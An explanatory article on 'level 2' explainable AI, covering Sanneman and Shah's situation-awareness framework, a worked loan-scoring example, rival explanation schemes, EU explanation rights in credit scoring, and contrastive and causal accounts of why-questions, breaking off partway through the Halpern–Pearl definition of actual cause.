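# Level 2 explainable AI: explaining why a system made a particular decision

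## Three levels of explanation and where the idea came from

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people the information they need to understand what an AI system does. For example, a customer may want to know why a bank's computer turned down a loan, or an engineer may want to know why a planetary rover stopped short of a rock. In 2020 Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT sorted this information into three levels. Level 1 covers what the system did, level 2 covers why it made that particular decision, and level 3 covers what it will do next or would do if things were different. The numbering comes from research on pilots, and several of the choices in it look arbitrary without that history.

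### A lender's scoring rule

The basic terms are easier to learn on a small example. Suppose a lender scores every applicant with this formula:

s = min(i, 5) − d(1 + m)

Here i is the applicant's income and d the applicant's debt, both in tens of thousands. The value of m is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 if not. The expression min(i, 5) is the smaller of i and 5, so income above 50,000 does not increase s any further. The lender approves the loan if s is at least 0 and rejects it otherwise.

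The formula and its pass mark make up a *model*, a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The *inputs* are the three facts about the applicant, and the *output* is the score and the resulting approval or rejection. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model uses or that a person can name. For the lender, the inputs and features are the same. For a photograph, the inputs are brightness values for thousands of dots, while a feature might be "red" or "round".

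*Parameters* are the numbers inside the model that stay the same for every applicant, such as the ceiling of 5 on income or the pass mark of 0. Someone at the lender could have picked these by hand. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a large body of past cases. A large neural network has billions of parameters, so nobody can find the reasons for its decisions just by reading them, as one can with the lender's formula.

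An applicant has an income of 60,000, debts of 30,000 and one missed payment, so i = 6, d = 3 and m = 1. The income counts as 5 because of the ceiling. The debt counts as 3 × 2 = 6. The score is −1, and the lender rejects the application.

*Explanation* has a broader meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) defines it as whatever information a person needs to work out how a system behaves, whether about the inputs, the model or the outputs. By that definition, a printout of the applicant's data is an explanation, even though it gives no reason for the decision. The definition covers only the content of an explanation. Whether to present that content as a sentence, a chart or a robot's gesture is a separate design problem.

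### What pilots needed to know

The three levels began as a description of what goes on in the mind of someone operating a complicated machine. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, became interested in *situation awareness* when automation spread through aircraft cockpits. The new "glass cockpits" took over much of the hands-on flying, and some pilots missed it. One pilot quoted in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* said that with the old cockpits "the workload was high but you were always aware" of what was going on. Pilots who used to struggle with too many tasks now had to supervise automated functions, which took a different sort of discipline.

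Mica Endsley is the researcher whose account of situation awareness became the standard one. Slides from February 2000 by Endsley's company, SA Technologies, list three typical things pilots say about their automation: "What is it doing now?", "Why is it doing that?" and "Well I've never seen that before!" According to the slides, this confusion comes from the complexity of the systems, displays on which a change of mode does not stand out, and training that leaves pilots with a poor mental picture of modes they rarely encounter.

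Endsley's 1995 definition has three parts that line up fairly well with those complaints. Level 1 is perceiving what is present in the surroundings, Level 2 is comprehending what it means, and Level 3 is projecting what will happen in the near future. For a pilot on approach, perception might be noticing that the aircraft is losing height quickly. Comprehension is understanding that the autopilot is holding a fixed rate of descent when the crew meant to set a fixed angle. Projection is working out that the aircraft will reach the ground short of the runway. Projection is the part that saves lives, but the pilot is unlikely to get there without the other two.

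Other researchers have defined situation awareness differently. Sanneman and Shah chose Endsley's version because it is the most widely used and because its division into levels is practical. A designer can list what a person has to know at each level and then check whether the person knows it. This check is possible because the situation has a true state, such as an aircraft's actual height, regardless of what the pilot believes. Researchers have since applied situation awareness to air traffic control, emergency management, health care and space missions.

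### From the operator's head to the operator's screen

Jessie Chen's group at the US Army Research Laboratory took the idea of situation awareness, which describes a person's knowledge, and applied it to the explanations a machine displays. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) is about *agents*, systems that choose actions for themselves, such as an unmanned vehicle that plans its own route. Earlier studies had found that operators doubted what their agents did because they could not tell what state the agent was in or why it behaved as it did. Chen and colleagues asked what an interface would have to show to prevent this, and answered with three levels modelled on Endsley's.

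At level 1, the operator sees the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent planned around, such as fuel, terrain or no-fly zones. Level 3 adds the projected outcome, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in the forecast. The group calls level 1 information the "what" and level 2 information the "why".

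One of the displays they discuss, a design by Kilgore and Voshell, shows how little a level 2 explanation may need to contain. The screen displays several unmanned vehicles that could go to a target. Vehicles that can arrive sooner have larger icons, and those with more suitable equipment for the task have more solid ones. If the planning software proposes a vehicle other than the nearest, the choice looks like a mistake on a plain map, but these icons let the operator see at a glance that the nearest vehicle lacks the right equipment. The operator here needs to know only the one constraint that settled the choice, not how the software searches through its options.

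In Endsley's theory, situation awareness is cumulative, the product of all the levels taken together. Chen and colleagues instead treated their levels as different aspects of transparency, some of which an operator may be able to do without. Someone with seconds to decide may need to know only what the agent proposes and how it is likely to turn out, and can skip the reasoning. So a display should include "why" information only when it helps the operator enough to justify the extra reading.

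They were also careful about trust. It would be natural to suppose that people trust a transparent machine more, and Chen and colleagues did not expect this in general. An operator who can see that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less. The result they were after was an operator who accepts the agent's suggestions when they are right and overrides them when they are wrong. (In simulator experiments that Chen, Barnes and colleagues reviewed some years later, operators did perform better as the agents became more transparent.)

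### The levels for AI systems in general

Sanneman and Shah took the same step for AI as a whole. Chen's model is about agents that plan. Much of what people want explained does no planning at all: a program that labels X-ray images, say, or a credit score. Their definitions therefore speak of systems and decisions in general terms:

- **Level 1, XAI for perception,** covers what a system did or is doing and which decisions it made. The information concerns inputs and outputs, and it answers "what" questions.
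- **Level 2, XAI for comprehension,** covers why the system acted as it did or reached a particular decision, and what this means in terms of the system's goals. The information usually concerns the model, and it answers "why" questions.
- **Level 3, XAI for projection,** covers what the system will do next, how it would behave in a similar situation, and what it would take to get a different outcome. It answers "what if" and "how" questions.

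Level 1 is trivial for the lender, but Sanneman and Shah point out that it can be hard for a system with very many inputs and outputs, of which only a handful matter to the person asking. Someone then has to decide which ones to include in the explanation.

Sanneman and Shah's definitions differ from those of Chen and colleagues in two places. Chen and colleagues put an agent's goals at level 1, as part of its current state, but Sanneman and Shah moved them to level 2 because a goal explains the action. If a rover is driving towards a ridge to look for water, its heading is level 1 information. Its goal of finding water, and the fact that water is more likely to be near the rocks on that ridge, are level 2 information. At level 3, Chen and colleagues covered only what is expected to follow from the current situation. Sanneman and Shah added counterfactual cases, meaning what the system would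 do if the inputs, the constraints or the model itself were different.

Sanneman and Shah also differ from Chen in starting with a person who has a job to do and asking what that person needs to know, whereas Chen's model starts with the agent and lists what it could disclose. In their rover example, an engineer monitors the vehicle's health while a scientist monitors its research. The engineer needs to know how much battery power the current path uses, and the scientist needs to know which properties of a rock, such as its colour, led the software to classify it as it did. Both are level 2 facts about the same machine, but giving both people all the information would make them worse at their jobs, because irrelevant information confuses people and takes up attention.

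This follows from Sanneman and Shah's view that the primary goal of XAI is for the people and the AI system to perform well together. Many researchers instead give transparency itself, or users' trust, as the motive. Sanneman and Shah imagine a medical imaging system that classifies certain conditions more accurately than its rivals but makes it harder for the doctor to notice its errors. The doctor and system together may then perform worse, even though the system itself is more accurate. On this view, an explanation is good to the extent that it helps prevent that.

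Sanneman and Shah acknowledge that explanations support situation awareness without guaranteeing it, and that situation awareness supports performance without guaranteeing it. A person can read a correct explanation and fail to take it in, or take it in and still choose badly. Their case for the three levels is also largely an argument by analogy. They reason that situation awareness helps pilots and other operators, and AI systems are one more thing to be aware of, so explanations should supply the matching kinds of information. They support this with the human factors literature and a worked example, but no experiment of their own. The three levels are a sensible way to sort information, but whether a particular level 2 explanation helps anyone still has to be tested with people.

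The 2022 article named the scheme SAFE-AI, kept the definitions, and added a longer review of existing techniques and two topics, workload and trust. The levels define what information a person needs but not how much of it they can absorb at once, so Sanneman and Shah drew on research on mental workload, including the old rule of thumb that people can hold seven items, give or take two, in short-term memory. They distinguish the load of a single message from the total load of messages over a period of work, because a designer can get either one wrong.

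They agree with Chen and colleagues that trust should match what the system can do. That may require a different kind of information. They imagine a factory robot that tells its human partner that it can lift parts of up to 10 kg, that it cannot sense whether a person is in its workspace, and that it places items correctly 90% of the time. This is useful to know before standing next to the robot, but it doesn't explain why the robot does any particular thing.

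### The rejected applicant, level by level

The same sorting works for the lender's decision.

| Level | Question | Fact about the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What happened? | The applicant had an income of 60,000, debts of 30,000 and a missed payment. The score was −1 and the lender rejected the application. |
| 2 | Why? | The missed payment doubled the weight of the debt, so that 30,000 counted as 60,000. |
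| 3 | What would have to differ? | With debts of 25,000 the score would have been 0, and the lender would have approved. |

The level 2 fact is true of this decision, but it does not give the applicant the whole model. Someone who knew only that fact might subtract a debt that counts as 60,000 from an income of 60,000, get a score of zero, and conclude that the lender should have approved the application. They would be missing the ceiling on income, which is another causal fact about the same rejection. An applicant who also knows the ceiling and the pass mark can calculate the level 3 fact: twice the debt must be no more than 50,000, so the debt must be no more than 25,000.

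Sanneman and Shah observe the same thing about their rover. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out level 3 information from level 2 information without help, by doing the right calculations. Often the calculations are too complex to do by hand or in the time available, so the system has to supply the level 3 information.

### Other scales with a "level 2"

Several other groups have numbered explanations, and their numbers mean different things. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020) proposed five levels, from 0 to 4, modelled on the levels of driving automation. The scale ranks systems by their ability to explain. At level 0, a system offers no explanation. At level 1, it offers one type, such as a heat map that marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to its classification.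 At level 2, it adds another type, such as a written description, so that a person who doesn't understand one may understand the other. At level 3, it takes account of what the person already knows, and at level 4, it allows a conversation.

Sanneman and Shah's levels conflict with those of Atakishiyev and colleagues, for example in where they place LIME, a popular technique that approximates a complicated model near one input with a much simpler one. Atakishiyev and colleagues place LIME at level 1 because it yields a single type of explanation, while Sanneman and Shah place it at level 2 because it addresses why the model gave a particular output.

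*Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) bases its levels of explanation on research on animal behaviour. A vervet monkey that raises the alarm when it sees a snake may be reacting without any intention. By analogy, a *zero-order* explanation accounts for a decision as a reaction to the immediate inputs. A *first-order* explanation includes the agent's own goals and beliefs. A *second-order* or "social" explanation includes what the agent takes others to be thinking, as when a self-driving car slows down because a pedestrian seemed intent on crossing. "Cultural" explanations are above this level and concern what others expect of the agent.

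Any explanation of the rejected applicant's score is zero-order, because the lender's formula has no goals or beliefs for a higher-order explanation to describe. Sanneman and Shah's level 2 would include explanations of different orders, since the doubled debt, the rover's search for water and the car's guess about the pedestrian all explain why a system did a particular thing. Dazeley and colleagues separate these cases because they think the field has spent most of its effort on zero-order explanations. They consider those explanations the foundation for the others, but not enough for people who have to share roads and homes with such machines.

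The most similar scheme appears in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020), a discussion document from the French supervisor of banks and insurers. It sets out four levels of depth for an explanation: observation, justification, approximation and replication. Observation covers what an algorithm is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs. Justification, the document's level 2, explains why the algorithm produces a given result. Approximation gives a working account of how the algorithm operates, and replication goes through code, data and parameters line by line to prove that it works correctly.

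How deep to go depends on who is asking and what could go wrong. Dupont and colleagues suggest level 2 for a customer who requests an insurance quote online, since the insurer has a duty to inform, and level 3 for someone who audits the same process. The team that validates a bank's internal model for calculating its solvency margin should get level 4. (Confusingly, the document also speaks of "level 2" staff, who are the compliance team.)

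Unlike Sanneman and Shah's level 2, justification can concern results in general as well as one specific result, and it may come with counterfactual examples. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that the missed payment doubled the weight of the debt, and that debts of 25,000 would have led to approval. The French supervisor could count the whole letter as level 2, but Sanneman and Shah would put the remark about 25,000 at level 3.

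## What counts as a level 2 explanation

According to Sanneman and Shah, level 2 explanations mainly aim to give people information about the causes within an AI system that bear on a particular instance or decision. They add that this information typically concerns the system's model and may cover only a limited part of it.

### The four conditions

A causal explanation picks out something that made a difference to the decision. The rejected loan applicant had an income of 60,000, debts of 30,000 and one missed payment. Without the missed payment the score would have been 5 − 3 = 2, and the lender would have approved the loan, so the missed payment counts as a cause. The last 10,000 of income does not, because the formula ignores income above 50,000. (Philosophers disagree about what causation is, but this simple test is enough for the lender.)

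This condition also separates explaining a decision from defending it. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between asking why a behaviour occurred and asking why it is correct. If the lender writes that people who miss payments default more often, that may be true and may be a good reason to have such a formula. But the formula doesn't use default rates, so the lender still hasn't told the applicant how the score came out at −1.

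The second condition is that the explanation concerns one decision. "Your missed payment doubled the weight of your debt" explains a particular rejection, while "The lender penalises missed payments" only describes the formula in general. The general statement is still true when an applicant has missed a payment but has no debts, but it doesn't explain that applicant's score, because doubling the weight of zero debt changes nothing.

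An example from Jacovi and colleagues illustrates the third condition, that the explanation draws on the model. A self-driving car is doing 50 km/h where the limit is 20, because debris on its camera led the software to misread the speed sign. It hits a bump that it could not observe, loses its steering and crashes into a wall. If someone asks why the car chose to drive at 50, a level 2 answer is that the software read the sign as 50 km/h and follows a rule to drive at or below the limit. The bump helped cause the crash but did not affect the choice of speed. The debris is harder to classify, because it is outside the model but changed the image that the model received, and whoever repairs the car needs to know about it. Sanneman and Shah write "typically", so a level 2 explanation can include a fact like that.

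The fourth condition allows an explanation to be incomplete. Citing the doubled debt counts as a level 2 explanation even though it leaves out the ceiling on income. Sanneman and Shah accept that someone with only a level 2 explanation may therefore be unable to make all the predictions they need.

### What a level 2 explanation can contain

For machine learning, Sanneman and Shah list several sorts of content. They give the list without examples, so the ones below are illustrations.

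| Content | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to inputs | Another 10,000 of debt would lower this applicant's score by 2. Another 10,000 of income would leave it unchanged. |
| Semantic features, meaning properties that people have words for | The classifier relied on the colour of the rock. |
| Simplified features or models | For anyone who has missed a payment and earns at least 50,000, the score is 5 − 2d. |
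| Clusters, meaning groups of similar cases | A shop's software offered a customer running shoes because it had grouped the customer with people who buy sports gear. |
| Abstracted model details | The formula compares what an applicant can afford with what the applicant owes. |

Clusters also appear in their examples of level 1 information. They don't comment on this, but it makes sense given what the system is for. If its job is to sort customers into groups, the group is the output, and telling someone their group only tells them what the system did. But the group is part of the reason for a decision when the system uses it to decide, for example, which offer to send.

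Explanations for agents and robots draw on a different list: goals, objectives, constraints, rules, policies, costs, rewards, and the conditions that must hold before an action or that hold after it. A rover might stay where it is because its arm must be folded before it can drive (a precondition), or take a longer route because the short one is too steep (a constraint). Sanneman and Shah's definition mentions goals, which are important for explaining a rover's decisions but hardly relevant to a credit score.

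These lists are broad, and Sanneman and Shah consider much of the XAI literature to be level 2 work. But whether an item on the list explains a decision depends on what the person wants to know. The sensitivity of a score to debt explains a rejection to an applicant who is puzzled about debt, but it may be useless to one who wants to know why a good salary did not help.

### The engineer and the scientist

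Sanneman and Shah's rover example shows how the content of an explanation depends on the person. The rover is searching for water and follows a learned exploration policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Driving and scientific work take time, and some rocks bring a higher reward than others. The rover has limited power and cannot cross some of the terrain. It has a camera and a machine learning system that classifies rocks. Both the engineer and the scientist can request new actions during the mission.

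| Level | Engineer | Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terrain; battery level; current path and next stop; next science action | Next science action; picture of the rock; the rock's classification |
| 2 | Map of path costs, with impassable ground at infinite cost; battery use for the current path and for each science action; reward for each science action | Reward for each science action; features, such as colour, that contributed to the classification; sensitivity to light |
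| 3 | How far the rover can drive on its present battery; charge left after each possible science action | Predicted classification of the rock under different lighting |

The engineer and the scientist share one level 2 item, the list of rewards, because both need to know why the rover goes to one rock and not another. Their other needs differ. The engineer has to stop the rover from stranding itself, so the relevant causes are slopes and battery use. The scientist has to decide whether to believe the software's label for a rock, and needs to know whether the rock's colour or misleading light led to that label. Designers can find out what each person needs by breaking down that person's tasks.

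The example is looser than the definition, however. A list of rewards is part of the rover's policy and stays the same whatever the rover does. It becomes an explanation when someone applies it to a particular choice. Suppose the rover drives past a grey rock to reach a red one further away. The reward is 3 for the grey rock and 8 for the red one, and the extra driving subtracts 2. The rover drove on because the red rock's net reward, 8 − 2 = 6, was higher than 3. Similarly, "This path uses 20% of the battery" is a fact about the path, but it becomes a reason once the engineer learns that the shorter path would have used 45%. The table is best read as a list of what the engineer and the scientist may need for their why-questions. Someone, or some program, still has to connect each item to the decision.

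### Naming the attributes and saying how the model used them

Raymond Sheh and Isaac Monteath's *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2018) distinguishes explanations that name only the attributes (their word for features) that went into a decision from those that also describe how the system used them. This distinction helps separate weaker level 2 explanations from stronger ones.

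For the rejected applicant, the weaker kind of explanation is "We based this decision on your income, your debts and your payment history." The applicant can learn from this that the lender did not use, for instance, a home address, but not which of the three facts led to the rejection, or whether a high income counted for or against them. The stronger kind is "Your missed payment doubled the weight of your debts, and we did not count your income above 50,000."

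Sanneman and Shah's level 2 includes explanations that only list the features behind a decision, as well as those that also say whether each feature made the decision more or less likely. The scientist's side of their table includes a list of the features that contributed to a rock's classification, with no requirement to say whether a reddish colour made the label more or less likely. But a list alone barely meets their condition that the explanation be causal. The lender could send the same letter about income, debts and payment history to every applicant, including those it approved, so the letter doesn't explain either a rejection or an approval.

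### Why the whole model is not the answer

A comprehensive model explanation describes how a whole model works for all inputs, but it can still fail to explain why the model made a particular decision. The most literal version would be a printout of every parameter. At 500 numbers a page, a network with a billion parameters would fill two million pages. In principle, a reader with enough time could repeat the whole calculation and get the same output. But this would only confirm what the reader already knew the network did, and they would still have to work out which parts of the calculation made the difference.

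The lender's formula is so short that the two kinds of explanation are nearly the same here. Given the formula and the three facts, a numerate applicant can find the reason for the rejection in a minute. But the applicant still has to work it out, because the formula doesn't show which of its parts mattered in this case. They must notice that m = 1 doubles d and that min(i, 5) caps the income, and then see that it took both to turn approval into rejection. Without the cap the score would have been 6 − 6 = 0, and without the missed payment it would have been 2. Either score passes.

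A good explanation of one decision can also leave most of the model unexplained. If a network rejects a photograph because it is too blurred, that reason may be all anyone needs to hear, even though they learn nothing from it about how the network treats sharp photographs. An engineer who has to certify the network needs a comprehensive explanation, or something close to one, because the engineer is asking how the network behaves in general.

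*Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) also has three layers derived from the work of Chen's group. Its "why" layer can contain either specific features of the situation or a complete description, depending on the task and the user. This is more permissive than Sanneman and Shah's definition, but under both definitions a few well-chosen features can be enough.

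### What the law requires for a refused customer

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much of a credit-scoring system a company must explain to the person it has scored. The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

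Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also pointed to a very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. In 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had infringed the GDPR. When the customer tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to specify what she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose scores from the six months before and after, calculated by the same rule, so that the customer could check the information. Together, these disclosures would come close to a comprehensive model explanation.

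In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union says the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Merely communicating an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. In a longer summary of the case, the Court rejects a detailed description of every step for the same reason, and adds that a complicated system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

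Under the ruling, therefore, disclosing the complete formula does not count as an explanation, for much the same reason that Sanneman and Shah would give. The ruling also requires what Sheh and Monteath would call the stronger kind of explanation. At one point the English text of the judgment mentions only "which" data the company used, but a description of the procedure and principles could hardly leave out how the data were used. The word "actually" matters because an account in which equal weighting leads to a good score cannot truly describe the process that produced a bad one, and the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the discrepancy.

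The Court also suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. An example is "With debts of 25,000 we would have approved the loan", which is a level 3 explanation. The Court wanted people to be able to contest decisions, and someone contesting a refusal can use both kinds of explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the supposedly secret information to a court or the supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

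Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), compiled after this summer's amendments, sets out who has it. The right belongs to people affected by a decision based on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

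The "main elements" of a decision sound like level 2 information. The system's role in the procedure is a different kind of information, because it includes what the staff did with the output. If a loan officer rejects everyone whose score is below zero without looking further, the applicant may want to know that, but could not learn it from any information about the formula. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so it matters most for decisions that the GDPR right does not cover, such as some in which a person makes the final decision after seeing a score.

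It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Its right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the amendments, which entered into force on 27 July according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. For the systems in Annex III, the sections that classify a system as high-risk and regulate it now apply only from 2 December 2027. A refused applicant could argue that being listed in Annex III is enough. A bank could reply that no listed system is legally high-risk until then. The bank's reading seems to fit the wording a little better, but it would make the right unusable for its first sixteen months. Meanwhile, the GDPR right, as the Court interpreted it, is safer to rely on.

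### Where level 3 begins

Sanneman and Shah divide level 3 predictions into two types. In *backward reasoning*, a person starts from the outcome they want and works out what would produce it. The applicant wants approval, so debts must come down to 25,000. In *forward simulation*, the person starts from a change and works out what will follow. If the applicant pays off 10,000, the score rises to 5 − 4 = 1 and the lender approves. Level 2 explains the decision the system made. Most explanations clearly belong to one level or the other, but several common kinds are hard to classify.

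Counterfactual explanations are level 3 by definition. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), which applies the levels to self-driving cars, likewise uses level 3 for explanations of what the car will do if the scene changes in a certain way. But level 2 is hard to separate from level 3 because causal explanations imply counterfactuals. Calling the missed payment a cause of the rejection implies that the lender would have approved the loan without it. Sanneman and Shah also expect why-questions to have a foil, the outcome the questioner had in mind instead, but they keep the answers at level 2. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* moves contrastive explanations up to its "what if" layer.

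Sanneman and Shah's placement seems the better one, judging by what an applicant would learn from each kind of statement. Suppose the lender writes only that debts of 25,000 would have led to approval. The applicant now knows what to change but not why the loan was refused, and may well conclude that the lender has a debt limit of 25,000 for everybody, when someone with the same income and no missed payments could owe 50,000. "Your missed payment doubled the weight of your debt" gives the reason but leaves the applicant to calculate the target.

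Sensitivities are the hardest case to classify. A sensitivity tells a person how much the output changes when an input changes, which sounds like a "what if", but Sanneman and Shah put it at level 2. In the rover example, the classifier's sensitivity to light is level 2 and its predicted output under different lighting is level 3. They must mean that a sensitivity shows which inputs this decision depended on, while a prediction gives the result in some other case. The lender's formula shows why the distinction is useful. At an income of 60,000, small changes in income do not affect the score, which helps to explain why a good salary did not prevent the rejection. But if the applicant's income fell to 40,000, the score would drop from −1 to −2, so the sensitivity at 60,000 does not predict the effect of larger changes.

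A large enough set of level 2 explanations can also add up to something more. LIME, for example, has a companion procedure, SP-LIME, that selects a few of LIME's approximations to give a more global picture of the features that matter in different situations. Sanneman and Shah think this could serve level 3 if the selection matched what people need for prediction. For the lender, four approximations would do:

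- s = i − d, for an income below 50,000 and no missed payment
- s = i − 2d, for an income below 50,000 and a missed payment
- s = 5 − d, for an income of 50,000 or more and no missed payment
- s = 5 − 2d, for an income of 50,000 or more and a missed payment

Each line explains individual decisions, and the four together are the entire model. A large network could need far more approximations than a person could read, and Sanneman and Shah warn that the approach may be intractable for very complex systems.

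A plan produced by a planning program is the program's output, so showing it to someone is level 1. When an agent is already carrying out the plan, Sanneman and Shah count it as level 3, because people can then see from it what the agent will do next. Their rover example does not quite fit this rule, because the engineer's level 1 information includes the current path and next stop of a rover that is already on its way. One could defend this by treating the path as the output of the rover's planner. Either way, the plan is not a level 2 explanation, because it may list a left turn at the crater without mentioning the slope on the right that made the turn necessary.

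### Can an explanation be about only one decision?

Jacovi and colleagues' view of explanation makes it hard to treat level 2 as a separate level. They draw on cognitive science, where many researchers hold that people seek explanations in order to generalise and predict, which for AI means generalising to other instances of the system's behaviour. So they call an explanation successful if it leaves the person with a *coherent* mental model, a picture of how the system works that further observations do not contradict. By that standard, an explanation would fail if people learned nothing from it about the system's other decisions, so any level 2 explanation that people understood would also be partly a level 3 explanation.

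Jacovi and colleagues are surely right that an applicant who is told that a missed payment doubled the weight of the debt will at once form expectations about other people. Suppose a friend with no missed payments earns 80,000 and owes 60,000. The applicant works out 8 − 6 = 2 and expects an approval. The lender rejects the friend, because the friend's income counts only as 5 and the score is −1. Jacovi and colleagues would not call this contradiction a failure, since it gives the applicant a reason to ask another question, learn about the ceiling, and correct the mistake. They consider the entire exchange to be the explanation, and it continues until a reasonable search finds no more contradictions.

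Sanneman and Shah write that level 2 explanations don't necessarily enable people to make every prediction they need, which allows that people can make some. They add that level 2 information can be extended or combined to support prediction. The objection therefore refutes only a stricter version of the distinction, in which level 2 information has no bearing on other cases.

The explanations still differ in what they claim. "The missed payment doubled the weight of your debt" is a claim about one rejection, and someone can check it against that rejection alone. The applicant's forecast about the friend is a separate claim, which can be false even if the explanation is true. Coherence cannot replace this check, because a person in a town where nobody earns more than 50,000 could wrongly believe for years that the lender counts income in full and never meet a contradiction. Jacovi and colleagues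 accept this consequence and treat faithfulness, how far an explanation describes what actually produced the decision, as useful but not necessary for an explanation to succeed. That seems too lenient for a customer who wants to contest a refusal, and the Court sets a stricter standard by referring to the procedure "actually applied".

People will apply an explanation to other cases whether or not it was meant to cover them. The lender's letter could therefore add a sentence about the limits of the reason, such as "A higher income would not have changed this result." This sentence is still about a single rejection, and it would have prevented the applicant's mistake about the friend.

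## Turning a why-question into a causal question about the model

A computer cannot answer "Why was I rejected?" until someone makes the question more precise. They have to decide which outcome needs explaining, find out what the applicant expected instead, and choose which facts about the case may vary. They can then rerun the program with some of those facts changed to see which made a difference. Usually several did, so someone also has to choose which ones to tell the applicant about.

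### The outcome and the foil

The question also needs to specify the outcome carefully, because the lender's program produced both a score of −1 and a rejection, and these have different causes. The applicant's income is a cause of the score being exactly −1, because an income of 40,000 would have made it −2. But it is not a cause of the rejection, because the program would have rejected the applicant at any income.

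Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only the first. The thing that happened is the *fact*, and the alternative is the *foil*.

The same why-question can have different foils. According to a well-known story, a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

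People are good at guessing a foil from context or tone of voice. Software has much less information to work with, and *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that it may be hard to get the foil from the person asking. A lender's website could ask customers whether they are comparing the result with that of an earlier application, with somebody else's result, or with what they had hoped for.

Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, gives the example of a person who wants to know which input led to the decision. This has no contrast in it, but the answer is at least part of an explanation. If the lender's records show debts of 30,000 and the applicant owes only 13,000, the applicant may need no other explanation. (Sanneman and Shah would call the recorded figure level 1 information.)

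### Comparing the fact with the foil

In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a *difference condition*, which says that an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates this with a toy program that identifies small animals by their body parts. In the program's table, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and only two wings.

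If someone asks why the program labelled a picture "bee" rather than "fly", a good answer mentions the stinger and the wings. The six legs are also a cause of the label, since the program would not label an eight-legged animal "bee". But flies have six legs too, so the legs don't help answer this question.

The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that "Why P rather than Q?" means no more than "Why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that answering the second question requires a full account of both P and not-Q, which people don't want. For example, someone who sees only that the animal has four wings already knows why it is a bee rather than a fly, but could not give all the causes of the label "bee".

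Temple's view does fit the lender, however. The program has only two possible decisions, so "rejected and not approved" means the same as "rejected", and the foil "approved" does not narrow the question at all. A comparison with a real person can narrow it. Suppose the applicant has two colleagues who also earn 60,000, and the lender approved both:

- Ana has debts of 30,000 and no missed payment, so her score is 5 − 3 = 2.
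- Ben has debts of 20,000 and a missed payment, so his score is 5 − 4 = 1.

"Why did you reject me and approve Ana?" has one answer, the missed payment, and "Why did you reject me and approve Ben?" has a different one, the extra 10,000 of debt. Miller treats comparisons of two actual cases as a separate kind of contrastive question, and he found that XAI research had neglected them. He mentions a study in which some intensive care doctors wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

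### A test for causes

To find causes automatically, a program needs an exact definition of "cause". Miller uses one that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005 and Halpern simplified in 2015. The definition starts from a *structural causal model*, a set of variables and equations. Factors outside the model determine the values of some variables, and each of the others has an equation that determines its value.

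Write M for the causal model (no connection with the lender's m) and u for the outside facts. Then (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in this case. The expression [X ← x′] stands for an *intervention*: give X the value x′ regardless of what its own equation says, and recalculate everything that depends on it. X = x is an *actual cause* of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
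- AC2: With some other value x′ for X, φ would have been false, perhaps while certain other variables W keep the values w that they actually had. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
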